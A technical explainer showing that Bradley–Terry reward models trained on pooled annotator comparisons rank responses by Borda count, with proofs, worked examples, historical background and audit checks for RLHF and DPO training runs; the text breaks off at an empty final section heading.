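# How Bradley–Terry reward models trained on pooled comparisons rank responses by Borda count

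## Reward models, pooled comparisons and the Borda count

A reward model is a function r(y) that gives each response y to a prompt a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgements of a language model's output, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A training set combines the choices of dozens of annotators or many more, and they often disagree.

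The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a single score and has no parameter for the person judging. When annotators have different preferences, fitting the model amounts to holding a vote, and under certain conditions the scores rank responses by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

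### Collecting the comparisons

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Each comparison enters the data as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

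Most of these comparisons got a label from just one contractor, because of cost. The team found that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. So on roughly a quarter of such judgements a different contractor would have given the opposite label, and the training data mostly don't record this disagreement.

Some interfaces record how strongly an annotator prefers one response over another. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no option for a tie. According to Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so slight and strong preferences look the same in the training data.

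Pooled comparisons are comparison labels from many annotators, combined without recording who gave which label. The win rate P(y≻z) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to z, and P(y≻y) is one half by convention.

### Fitting the scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who compares responses y and z prefers y with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is a response's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a 50% chance that the annotator prefers y, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks y. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would change none of these probabilities.

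Developers choose the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores under which the labels they actually collected are most probable. This is the same as minimising the logistic loss,

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the chosen response in each and y⁻ the rejected one. If the chosen response already leads by 1, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If the two scores are level it adds 0.69, and if the chosen response trails by 1 it adds 1.31. Training moves the scores to bring the total down.

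Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses, and 73 choose y while 27 choose z. Raising y's reward relative to z's lowers the loss on 73 labels and raises it on 27. The two effects balance when the reward gap is log(73/27), or about 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, the share of annotators who chose y. With only two responses, the model can match any split that is not unanimous.

In practice, r is a neural network, so that it can also score responses nobody has compared. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output one number for each prompt-response pair.

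### Using the score in training

The language model's probabilities over possible responses make up what researchers call its policy, π. Training raises the average score of the responses that π produces, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref that training started from:

average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. For a fixed prompt, the exact solution makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

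The exponential magnifies small differences in score. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference among annotators. With β at 0.1, the solution makes the higher-scoring response e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Actual training stops short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction, so users may see almost nothing but the response that scored slightly higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors in combining people's judgements that look minor in the reward model can grow large at this stage.

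Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around, so that the score is written in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt but not the response, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between scores. This leaves the same logistic loss with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the score, and a developer can minimise it by adjusting the language model directly. The method handles disagreement in the same way as before, since comparisons are still pooled without annotators' names and each response still gets one implicit score.

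### Noise around one scale, or people who want different things

The Bradley–Terry model describes annotators who share a single scale of quality but make errors when judging responses on it. Under this model, everyone would rank y above z given enough care, and the 27 who chose z made a mistake. If that is true, the errors average out with more labels, and the fitted scores approach the shared scale.

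The same 73 to 27 split could also come from 73 people who always prefer y and 27 who always prefer z, all labeling without error. The labels would be identical, so the fitted gap would still be 1.

With three responses, a Bradley–Terry model may not fit the choices of people with steady but different rankings. Suppose y beats z 73% of the time and z beats a third response, w, 73% of the time. In the model, each of these win rates corresponds to a score gap of 1. Gaps add, so the gap between y and w is 2, and y should beat w 88% of the time. But among such people, y's win rate over w could be anything from 46% to 100%, so a majority could even prefer w to y. Unless that rate is 88%, no set of scores matches all three win rates, and the best fit is a compromise among them.

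The evidence leans against treating disagreement between annotators as mostly noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, it found annotators on opposite sides in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and prompts open to more than one reading played a part in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts that some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. These shares are imprecise because the samples were small and three researchers who sorted the same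 examples agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, it seems safe to say that most of the disagreement did not come from carelessness. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites language-processing research that similarly traces disagreement to ambiguous text, subjective interpretation and differences in values.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Formally, the value of a response is u(y, h), where h is the hidden context and varies from one comparison to the next. Given h, the annotator always picks the response with the higher value, and a tie counts as half a vote for each. The win rate P(y≻z) is the average of these choices over h. A 73% win rate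 can therefore arise without any randomness in anyone's judgement.

They distinguish four sources. The most obvious is that the labels come from different people. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The answer depends partly on the user's income, which the reward model never receives.

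Another source is a mixture of labelling criteria. In one part of Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. If a developer trains one reward model on both parts, the criterion is hidden from the model. The same thing can happen within a single dataset. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each annotator can be consistent, so asking them to repeat their judgements will not expose the difference.

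Hidden context can also include facts that the annotator sees but the reward model does not, such as the date of the comparison.

The remaining source is inconsistent judgement, where the same person would answer differently on another day or if the question were worded differently. This includes ordinary noise, so the Bradley–Terry model is itself a special case of hidden context in which the randomness follows a particular pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but they argue that some answers reflect no preference and others depend on the wording of the question or the order of presentation. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Such inconsistency affects the labels themselves, so it is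 a problem for any rule that combines them.

### Counting ballots three ways

When disagreement reflects what people want, we need a voting rule to turn many judgements into one order. *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026), gives an example with 100 voters and five alternatives in which several well-known rules elect different winners. This can happen with as few as nine voters. Suppose nine colleagues rank four options for lunch.

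| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | sushi | curry | pizza | salad |
| 1 | sushi | pizza | salad | curry |
| 3 | pizza | salad | curry | sushi |
| 2 | curry | pizza | salad | sushi |

Plurality counts only first-place votes. Sushi wins with four, ahead of pizza with three and curry with two, although the other five colleagues all put sushi last.

Head-to-head majority compares the options two at a time, and the one that more voters rank higher wins. Curry beats sushi, pizza and salad by 5 to 4 each. An option that beats every other option is called a Condorcet winner.

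The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each option points based on where each voter ranks it. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. Pizza gets 18 points, curry 15, sushi 12 and salad 9, so pizza wins. Borda and his contemporary Condorcet argued over which kind of winner should be elected. There are good arguments on both sides, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

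The Borda count can be calculated from head-to-head results alone, so it doesn't require full rankings from annotators, who compare only two responses at a time. The next table shows how many of the nine colleagues rank the option in each row above the option in each column.

| | sushi | curry | pizza | salad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| curry | 5 | – | 5 | 5 | 15 |
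| pizza | 5 | 4 | – | 9 | 18 |
| salad | 5 | 4 | 0 | – | 9 |

The totals are the Borda points. An option earns one point on a ballot for each option ranked below it, and each of those points is a head-to-head vote won. Adding up the votes by ballot or by opponent gives the same sum, an identity that also appears in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*. Dividing by nine turns the votes into win rates. Pizza's are 5/9 against sushi, 4/9 against curry and 9/9 against salad, which average 0.625 when the one half it gets against itself is included. The same calculation gives curry 0.542, sushi 0.458 and salad 0.375. The order matches that of the points because averaging only rescales them.

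For reward models, the Borda count of a response y is this average win rate against a response z drawn from the sampling distribution μ, the distribution that supplies the two responses in each comparison:

Borda(y) = average of P(y≻z) over z drawn from μ.

In the lunch example μ gives each option the same weight, and the formula reproduces the ballot count exactly.

The table also shows why curry and pizza swap places between head-to-head majority and the Borda count. Curry wins three contests by one vote each. Pizza loses one contest by one vote and wins another by 9 to 0. The Borda count includes the full margin of that win, but head-to-head majority counts it the same as a one-vote win.

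Pooled comparisons are enough to compute either result, since both need only win rates. Plurality requires knowing which option each annotator ranked first, and pooled comparisons do not record that. A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting keeps the winner of each pair but discards the margin, which leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the individual labels keeps the margins. If nine annotators with these rankings supplied the comparisons, that fit would still put the four options in a single order, so the developer would have applied a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

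## Working out what the reward model will rank first

If the nine colleagues from the lunch example each compare every pair of options, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices will rank pizza first, then curry, sushi and salad. A developer can predict this ranking without training the model, because it is the order of the Borda counts.

The general result, which Halpern and colleagues state for a single prompt, needs a few conditions. The two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same sampling distribution μ. The number of comparisons is unlimited. Training can set the score of each response separately, without moving any other score. Finally, the loss has a minimum at which all the scores are finite. Then for any two responses y and y′ that μ can produce,

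r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

With unlimited comparisons, the share of labels that favour y over z equals the true win rate P(y≻z), so there is no sampling noise. The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, whereas in a neural network, changing one response's score also shifts the scores of similar responses. Because responses are drawn independently, each one faces the same mix of opponents. Real training runs meet these conditions only approximately. The theorem holds whatever the reason annotators disagree, whether they are careless, have steady but opposite tastes, or are a mixture of the two.

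### An example with three responses

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a small example in one of their proofs. A prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, which μ weights equally. People fall into three groups, which value the responses as follows.

| Share of people | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | a, b, c |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
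| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | c, b, a |

Everyone always picks the response they value more, so the labels contain no noise. The 60% group prefers a to both alternatives and everyone else puts a last, so a beats b and c 60% of the time each. Only the 10% group prefers c to b, so b beats c 90% of the time. The next table shows how often the response in each row beats the response in each column, and the average of each row.

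| | a | b | c | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The reward model will therefore rank b first, although a wins both of its head-to-head votes and has the highest average value. Among 100 people, a gets 60 votes against b and 60 against c, for a total of 120. Response b gets only 40 votes against a but 90 against c, for a total of 130.

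An auditor needs only the win rates and μ to find the response the reward model will rank first. The auditor averages each response's win rates, weighting each opponent by how often μ produces it, and sorts the responses by that average.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof starts with a single pair. Let d = r(y) − r(z) be the score gap and P the true win rate of y over z. The average loss on a comparison between the two is

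ℓ(d) = −P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d).

The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), so the slope of this loss with respect to d is

−P(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − P)σ(d) = σ(d) − P.

The slope of the pair's loss with respect to y's score is the fitted win rate minus the true one. If the current scores imply that y beats z 46% of the time and the true rate is 60%, the slope is −0.14, so raising y's score would lower the loss.

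With three or more responses, y meets several opponents, and a single score has to serve for all of them. A comparison between y and a different response z comes up with probability 2μ(y)μ(z), where the 2 reflects that y can be either the first or the second draw. Adding up the slopes over all opponents gives the effect of r(y) on the expected loss per comparison, L:

slope of L in r(y) = 2μ(y) · average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)],

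with z drawn from μ. The average includes the case where z is y itself, but that term is σ(0) − ½ = 0. It therefore makes no difference whether the developer keeps or discards pairs of identical responses.

At the best fit, no small change in any score lowers the loss, so this slope is zero for every response. That requirement is the first-order condition. Any response that appears in the data has a positive μ(y), which divides out and leaves

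Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the average true win rate of y, which is its Borda count by definition. The right side is the average win rate that the scores imply.

For the last step, let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)), which is the average win rate of a response with score t against opponents drawn from μ. Because σ is increasing, f is increasing. It is also the same function for every response, since all responses face the same distribution of opponents. The first-order condition is then Borda(y) = f(r(y)). A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and responses with equal Borda counts must have equal scores, which proves the theorem.

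Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for the case in which every pair is equally likely, and they allow a penalty of (λ/2)Σr(y)² on large scores, which guarantees a finite minimum. In this case, the penalty adds the same multiple of r(y) to f(r(y)) for every response. The sum is still increasing in r(y), so the penalty doesn't change the order. Their proof, in the appendix, is by contradiction. The inequality signs in its final line are printed the wrong way round, but the proof works once they are flipped.

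When annotators share one scale of quality and err at random, Borda counts put the responses in the same order as that scale. The model ranks by Borda count whether or not annotators share a scale, so an auditor can't treat Borda ranking as evidence that they disagree.

### Solving for the scores

The first-order condition determines the scores as well as their order, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, report that they know of no general formula for the solution. For three responses it is easy to find numerically. Only differences between scores matter, so set r(c) = 0. Leaving out each response's comparison with itself, a's total win rate is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and b's is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. The conditions are

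σ(r(a) − r(b)) + σ(r(a)) = 1.2,

σ(r(b) − r(a)) + σ(r(b)) = 1.3.

The condition for c adds nothing new, since the three totals always sum to 3.

An old iterative method solves these equations without any calculus. Write u(y) = e^(r(y)), start every u at 1, and repeatedly replace each u(y) with

(total win rate of y) ÷ (sum over the other responses z of 1/(u(y) + u(z))).

After each pass, we rescale so that u(c) = 1. One pass gives scores of 0.88 for a and 0.96 for b. Two passes give 1.02 and 1.14, and by the fourth the scores have settled, to two decimals, at r(a) = 1.03 and r(b) = 1.17. A reward model would reach these scores with unlimited data from this population.

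The fitted win rates follow from the score gaps.

| Contest | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The fitted model predicts the wrong preference rate for every pair, and it ranks a and b in the wrong order. More labels from the same people would not help, because the table is already based on unlimited labels.

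No set of scores can match all three contests. The score gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c, so scores that matched a's 60% against b and b's 90% against c would have a beating c 93% of the time. But a beats c only 60% of the time, because the 40% of people who put a last also prefer c to it. The best fit spreads the resulting error over the three pairs.

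Each error is 0.14 in size, and the errors cancel for each response. The fit understates a's win rate over b by 0.14 and overstates its win rate over c by the same amount, so a's total is correct at 0.46 + 0.74 = 1.20. The totals for b and c are also correct. With three equally sampled responses, the errors are always equal in size, because each response has only two opponents and its error against one must offset its error against the other.

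### Matching total wins

The first-order condition therefore makes each response's fitted overall win rate equal its true one, but the fitted win rates for individual pairs can still be wrong. Borda counts calculated from the fitted win rates are the same as those calculated from the true ones.

Rewriting the loss for a single pair shows why the totals are all that matters. An equivalent form is

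ℓ(d) = log(1 + e^d) − P·d.

The true win rate appears only in the last term, multiplied by the score gap. When we add up those terms over all pairs, each r(y) is multiplied by a number that depends only on how often y won. The rest of the loss depends on which comparisons took place but not on which response won. So the scores depend only on each response's total wins and how often each pair was compared. Statisticians call the win totals a sufficient statistic.

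*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) illustrates this with data that include a cycle, in which k beats l, l beats m and m beats k. If all three results are reversed, each item still has one win and one loss from these contests, so the win totals don't change and neither do the fitted scores.

The same operation on the running example produces a different population with the same reward model. Suppose 10% of people rank the responses a > b > c, 30% rank them a > c > b, 40% rank them b > a > c, and 20% rank them b > c > a. Now a beats b only 40% of the time, compared with 60% in the first population, while a beats c 80% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time. The totals are again 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5, and the fitted scores are again 1.03, 1.17 and 0. An auditor who has only the scores cannot tell the two populations apart, and would need the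 win rates to find out whether the majority prefers a or b.

Many other sets of win rates share these totals, but Hamilton and colleagues explain that the fit always gives the set with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Roughly, the fitted win rates are as close to even as they can be while still giving every response the right number of wins. They need not resemble those of any actual group of annotators, and in the running example they don't resemble those of either group.

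### From scores to the trained language model

The theorem describes the reward model, but users interact with the language model trained on it. In the exact solution given earlier, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The ratio of a response's trained probability to its starting probability, π(y)/π_ref(y), therefore rises with r(y) and follows the Borda order, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

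The same holds for DPO. Every choice of scores corresponds to exactly one policy, given π_ref and β, so minimising the DPO loss over all possible policies is the same problem as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all possible scores. The first-order condition becomes

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(z)/π_ref(z))).

The right side increases with π(y)/π_ref(y), so the previous proof's argument applies again. Shirali and colleagues prove this version. In their model, people belong to types, each with its own reward function, and each person chooses with Bradley–Terry noise around their type's reward function. The groups in the running example are noiseless instead, but the loss depends only on the resulting win rates. Shirali and colleagues also prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model, so pooled comparisons can violate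 the model even if every annotator follows it exactly. According to the same paper, identity preference optimization, another direct method, uses the Borda count itself as its objective.

In the running example, suppose the starting model produces a, b and c equally often. With β = 1, the exact solution produces b 46% of the time, a 40% and c 14%. With β = 0.1, it produces b 81% of the time, a 19% and c almost never. The scores of a and b differ by only 0.15, which corresponds to a 54% win rate for b, but at β = 0.1, b is about four times as common as a.

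However, the response that the reward model ranks first may not be the one that the trained model produces most often. Suppose the starting model produces a 60% of the time, b 10% and c 30%, and β is again 0.1. The trained model would still produce a more often than b, by 58% to 42%. But b's probability would be 4.2 times its starting value and a's only 0.97 times, so the ratios of trained to starting probability are in Borda order even though the trained probabilities are not. Someone who audits a DPO model this way therefore needs the starting model's probabilities as well as the trained model's.

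### Chess tournaments and earlier proofs

Borda's memoir on elections appeared in the French Royal Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781. The connection to maximum likelihood came from chess about a century and a half later, in a paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo that some sources date to 1928 and others to 1929. An English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (Zermelo, 2001), opens with the usual tournament format of the time, in which every player met every other a fixed number of times and organisers ranked the players by games won.

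Zermelo wanted to rate players who had not all met equally often. He assumed what we now call the Bradley–Terry model and chose the playing strengths that made the recorded results most probable. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo also proved that when every pair of players meets equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores. This is the Borda result for a uniform μ, with games in place of votes. The proof required a condition on the results that ensures the strengths can be estimated.

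David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, write that statisticians learned of the paper only in the mid-1960s, through the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser, although Glickman found a citation from 1955. By then, others had rediscovered much of it. In 1952, Bradley and Terry published the same model for comparing experimental treatments, with the same equation setting actual wins equal to expected wins and the same iterative method used above. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* recounts that Bradley and Terry recommended comparing treatments on the logarithmic scale. Reward models now output the logarithm of a Bradley–Terry strength.

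Lester Ford proved the ranking result again in 1957, apparently without knowing of either earlier paper. He also showed that the best fit is finite and unique if, however we split the players into two groups, someone in the second group has beaten someone in the first. The running example satisfies this condition because each response sometimes loses to each of the others.

Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 why the logistic function matters here. Among models in which the win probability depends on the difference between two scores, the Bradley–Terry model is the only one whose maximum-likelihood ranking always agrees with total wins in a balanced tournament. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces σ with the cumulative normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits, so a developer who switched to it would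 probably see few changes in order, but the theorem would no longer guarantee the Borda order.

Henry Daniels restated the equation in a 1969 paper on round-robin tournaments. In 1983 Thomas Jech returned to it for incomplete tournaments and argued for it as a principle, since it seems odd for a rating based only on results to imply that a team should have won more games than it did. Jech claimed to have found the one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues consider this claim a little bold and point out that a finite set of results can be a biased sample. Their objection is fair for sport, where a team's wins are partly luck. Unlimited comparisons remove the luck, but total wins may still be the wrong thing to match when people disagree.

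Halpern and colleagues observe that everyone from Zermelo to Jech assumed that a Bradley–Terry model generated the results. The algebra works without this assumption because it takes the win rates as given, but the assumption affects what the ranking means. In a chess tournament that follows the model, a cycle of wins is due to chance, so averaging over it is sensible. In the running example, the mismatch between the pairs reflects what three groups of people want.

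Later papers returned to Borda count. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the modern theorem. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal explored related results in 2014 while studying how ranking algorithms converge as the number of comparisons grows. Unlike these papers, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) considered annotators whose identity or purpose the data omit, and proved the result for any win rates that hidden context can produce. The proof above uses the version with a general sampling distribution, from the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues.

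### A test on synthetic data

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the prediction on artificial data. Each response is a number x between 0 and 1, and a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A response below 0.8 is worth x regardless of the hidden variable. A response of 0.8 or more is worth 2x if the hidden variable is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The lower range could represent responses that are easy to judge, and the upper range responses that people either love or find useless.

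The average value of every response is x, since the mean of 2x and 0 is also x. A model that learned average value would produce a straight line, with the best response at x = 1. If μ is uniform, however, the Borda count is x + 0.1 for responses below 0.8 and (x + 0.1)/2 for responses at or above 0.8. It rises to almost 0.9 just below the threshold, drops to 0.45 at the threshold, and recovers only to 0.55 at x = 1. The response with the highest average value therefore has the same Borda count as the response at x = 0.45.

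When they fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons from this setting, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average value. Their theorem covers a finite list of responses, and the responses here form a continuous range, so the result adds a little to the proof. But the test is easy, because each response is a single number and the experimenters control where the comparisons come from. A reward model for text has to learn from a limited number of comparisons to score long responses it has never seen, and the experiment provides no evidence about how closely such a model would follow the Borda count.

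## Checking whether the result applies to a given training run

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their synthetic data to meet the theorem's conditions. A real training set usually violates at least one of them, and some violations matter much more than others. Most of the checks need only the comparison log, which lists the two responses in each pair and the annotator's choice, so an auditor can run them before training.

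### How the responses are paired

The proof requires every response to face the same mix of opponents, which independent draws from μ guarantee. Suppose a developer instead compares a with b and b with c equally often, but never a with c. With the same people as in the running example, a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. The model has two score gaps to fit two win rates, so it reproduces both rates exactly. It scores a above b by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and b above c by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so it ranks a first.

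Response b wins 40% of its comparisons with a and 90% of its comparisons with c, an average of 65%, while a wins only 60% of its comparisons. An auditor who sorted the responses by overall win rate would wrongly predict that b scores highest. The scores also imply that a would beat c 93% of the time. The true rate is 60%, but the data contain no comparisons between a and c to correct the error.

An equation in Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, covers any way of choosing pairs. Let ν(y,z) be the share of comparisons that pair y with z. At the best fit, every response y satisfies

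sum over z of ν(y,z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of ν(y,z) · P(y≻z),

where z runs over the other responses. Each response's fitted wins still equal its actual wins. But the left side is now a different function of r(y) for each response, because each response has its own mix of opponents, and the last step of the earlier proof needed one function for all of them. Without a single μ the Borda count has no definition either, and Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the result.

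An auditor can still find the ranking by solving the equations. The iterative method from the previous section works if each opponent's term carries its weight: replace u(y) with

(sum over z of ν(y,z) · P(y≻z)) ÷ (sum over z of ν(y,z)/(u(y) + u(z))).

When the compared pairs form a chain, or any other pattern without loops, fitting requires no iteration. The fit matches every observed win rate, and the gap between two responses' scores is the sum of the log-odds along the path between them.

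Gölz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad the top-ranked response can be, using three groups of equal size and a long sequence of responses. Each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. The table uses a noise level at which someone who values two responses at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. They construct each new response by cutting the value to zero for the group that likes the current one most and raising it for each of the other groups by somewhat less than half of what the first group lost.

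| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average value | Win rate over the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 51% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55% |

Each response narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average value. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, the fit ranks the newest response first. Scores fitted to these three win rates imply that the fourth response beats the first 58% of the time, but in a direct vote the first would win 56% of the time. As the sequence gets longer, the average value of the top-ranked response falls towards zero.

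This is a worst case, but a milder version could easily arise when a developer collects data in rounds and each round compares the newest model's responses with the previous model's. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, also fits a Bradley–Terry model to its votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

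You can check the pairing by grouping the responses by something the log records, such as the model that wrote them or the round of collection, and counting how often each pair of groups is compared. Under independent sampling, comparisons between two different groups g and h make up a share 2μ(g)μ(h) of the total. The main thing to look for is pairs of groups that are almost never compared.

The condition can still hold when annotators rank several responses at once, as OpenAI had them do for InstructGPT. If the responses in each set are independent draws from μ, so are the two in any pair, and the expected loss depends only on how often each pair appears. Keeping only the best and worst response from each ranking breaks the condition, because the annotators' choices then determine which pairs enter the data.

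A developer might also always pair a response from one model with a response from another. If the two models never produce the same response, all of the first model's responses face the same opponents, so the proof applies among them and the reward model ranks them by win rate against the second model's responses. It likewise ranks the second model's responses by win rate against the first's. But the proof doesn't establish how a response from one model ranks against a response from the other.

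### Whether the best fit is finite

The theorem assumes that the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. To check this, we can draw an arrow from y to z whenever y has beaten z at least once. The loss has such a minimum exactly when we can follow the arrows from every response to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives this version of Ford's 1957 condition.

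The Borda result can fail to apply when no response in one group is ever compared with a response in another. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that no amount of data can then rank responses across the two groups. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so responses to different prompts form separate groups, and the Borda result applies to each prompt on its own.

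The condition also fails when two groups are compared but one wins every time. Training can then always lower the loss by widening the gap between their scores, so the scores never converge. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that some fitted probabilities reach 1 in this case.

The best fit can still be finite when one pair is unanimous. If the 10% of people in the running example who prefer c to b change their ranking to b, c, a, everyone prefers b to c. But c still beats a 40% of the time and a beats b 60% of the time, so the arrows lead from c to b through a and the best fit is finite. The fitted win rate of b over c is only 82%.

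A quicker check errs on the safe side. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives as a sufficient condition that the comparisons link all the responses and that, in every compared pair, each response has beaten the other at least once. With 20 labels per pair, the original running example would fail this check about 12% of the time, because c would never beat b. In most of those cases, the arrows would still connect all the responses.

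With unlimited independent comparisons, infinite gaps between scores don't change the order. Suppose every response in group G always beats every response in group H. Then every member of G has a higher Borda count than any member of H. Members of G all have the same record against H, so only the comparisons inside G affect their order, and the theorem applies to those. But the gap between the two groups' scores keeps growing during training, so its size depends on when training stops. This matters when the developer later trains a language model on the scores.

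Most prompts in real datasets fail Ford's condition. On a prompt with two responses and one label, the winner has never lost, and neither has the top response when a single annotator ranks nine responses. If each response had its own score, training would push these scores apart until the developer stopped it or a penalty on large scores kept them from moving further apart.

### Penalties on large scores

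When μ gives every response the same weight, a penalty of λ times the sum of r(y)² leaves the Borda order unchanged, as the previous section showed. Unequal sampling is different. The loss has slope 2μ(y)·[f(r(y)) − Borda(y)] in r(y), and the penalty adds 2λr(y). Setting the total to zero and dividing by 2μ(y) gives

Borda(y) = f(r(y)) + (λ/μ(y)) · r(y).

The last term is larger for rarely sampled responses, so the right side is no longer the same function for every response. Borda(y) and f(r(y)) both lie between 0 and 1, so no score can be further from zero than μ(y)/λ. A response that rarely appears in the data therefore gets a score near zero, however good or bad people think it is.

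A penalty can change the order. With the win rates of the running example, if μ produces a and c 49% of the time each and b 2% of the time, the Borda counts are 0.647 for b, 0.551 for a and 0.443 for c. Without a penalty, b's score is about 0.4 higher than a's. With λ = 0.02, the scores are 0.13 for a, 0.11 for b and −0.24 for c, so a comes first.

A developer can avoid this by adding λ(r(y)² + r(z)²) to the loss of each comparison between y and z, which penalises each response in proportion to how often it appears instead of penalising every response once. Then μ(y) cancels, leaving Borda(y) = f(r(y)) + 2λr(y), so the scores still rank responses by Borda count. Neither formula applies to weight decay, the usual penalty in neural network training, because it shrinks the network's parameters rather than its scores.

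### Scores that share parameters
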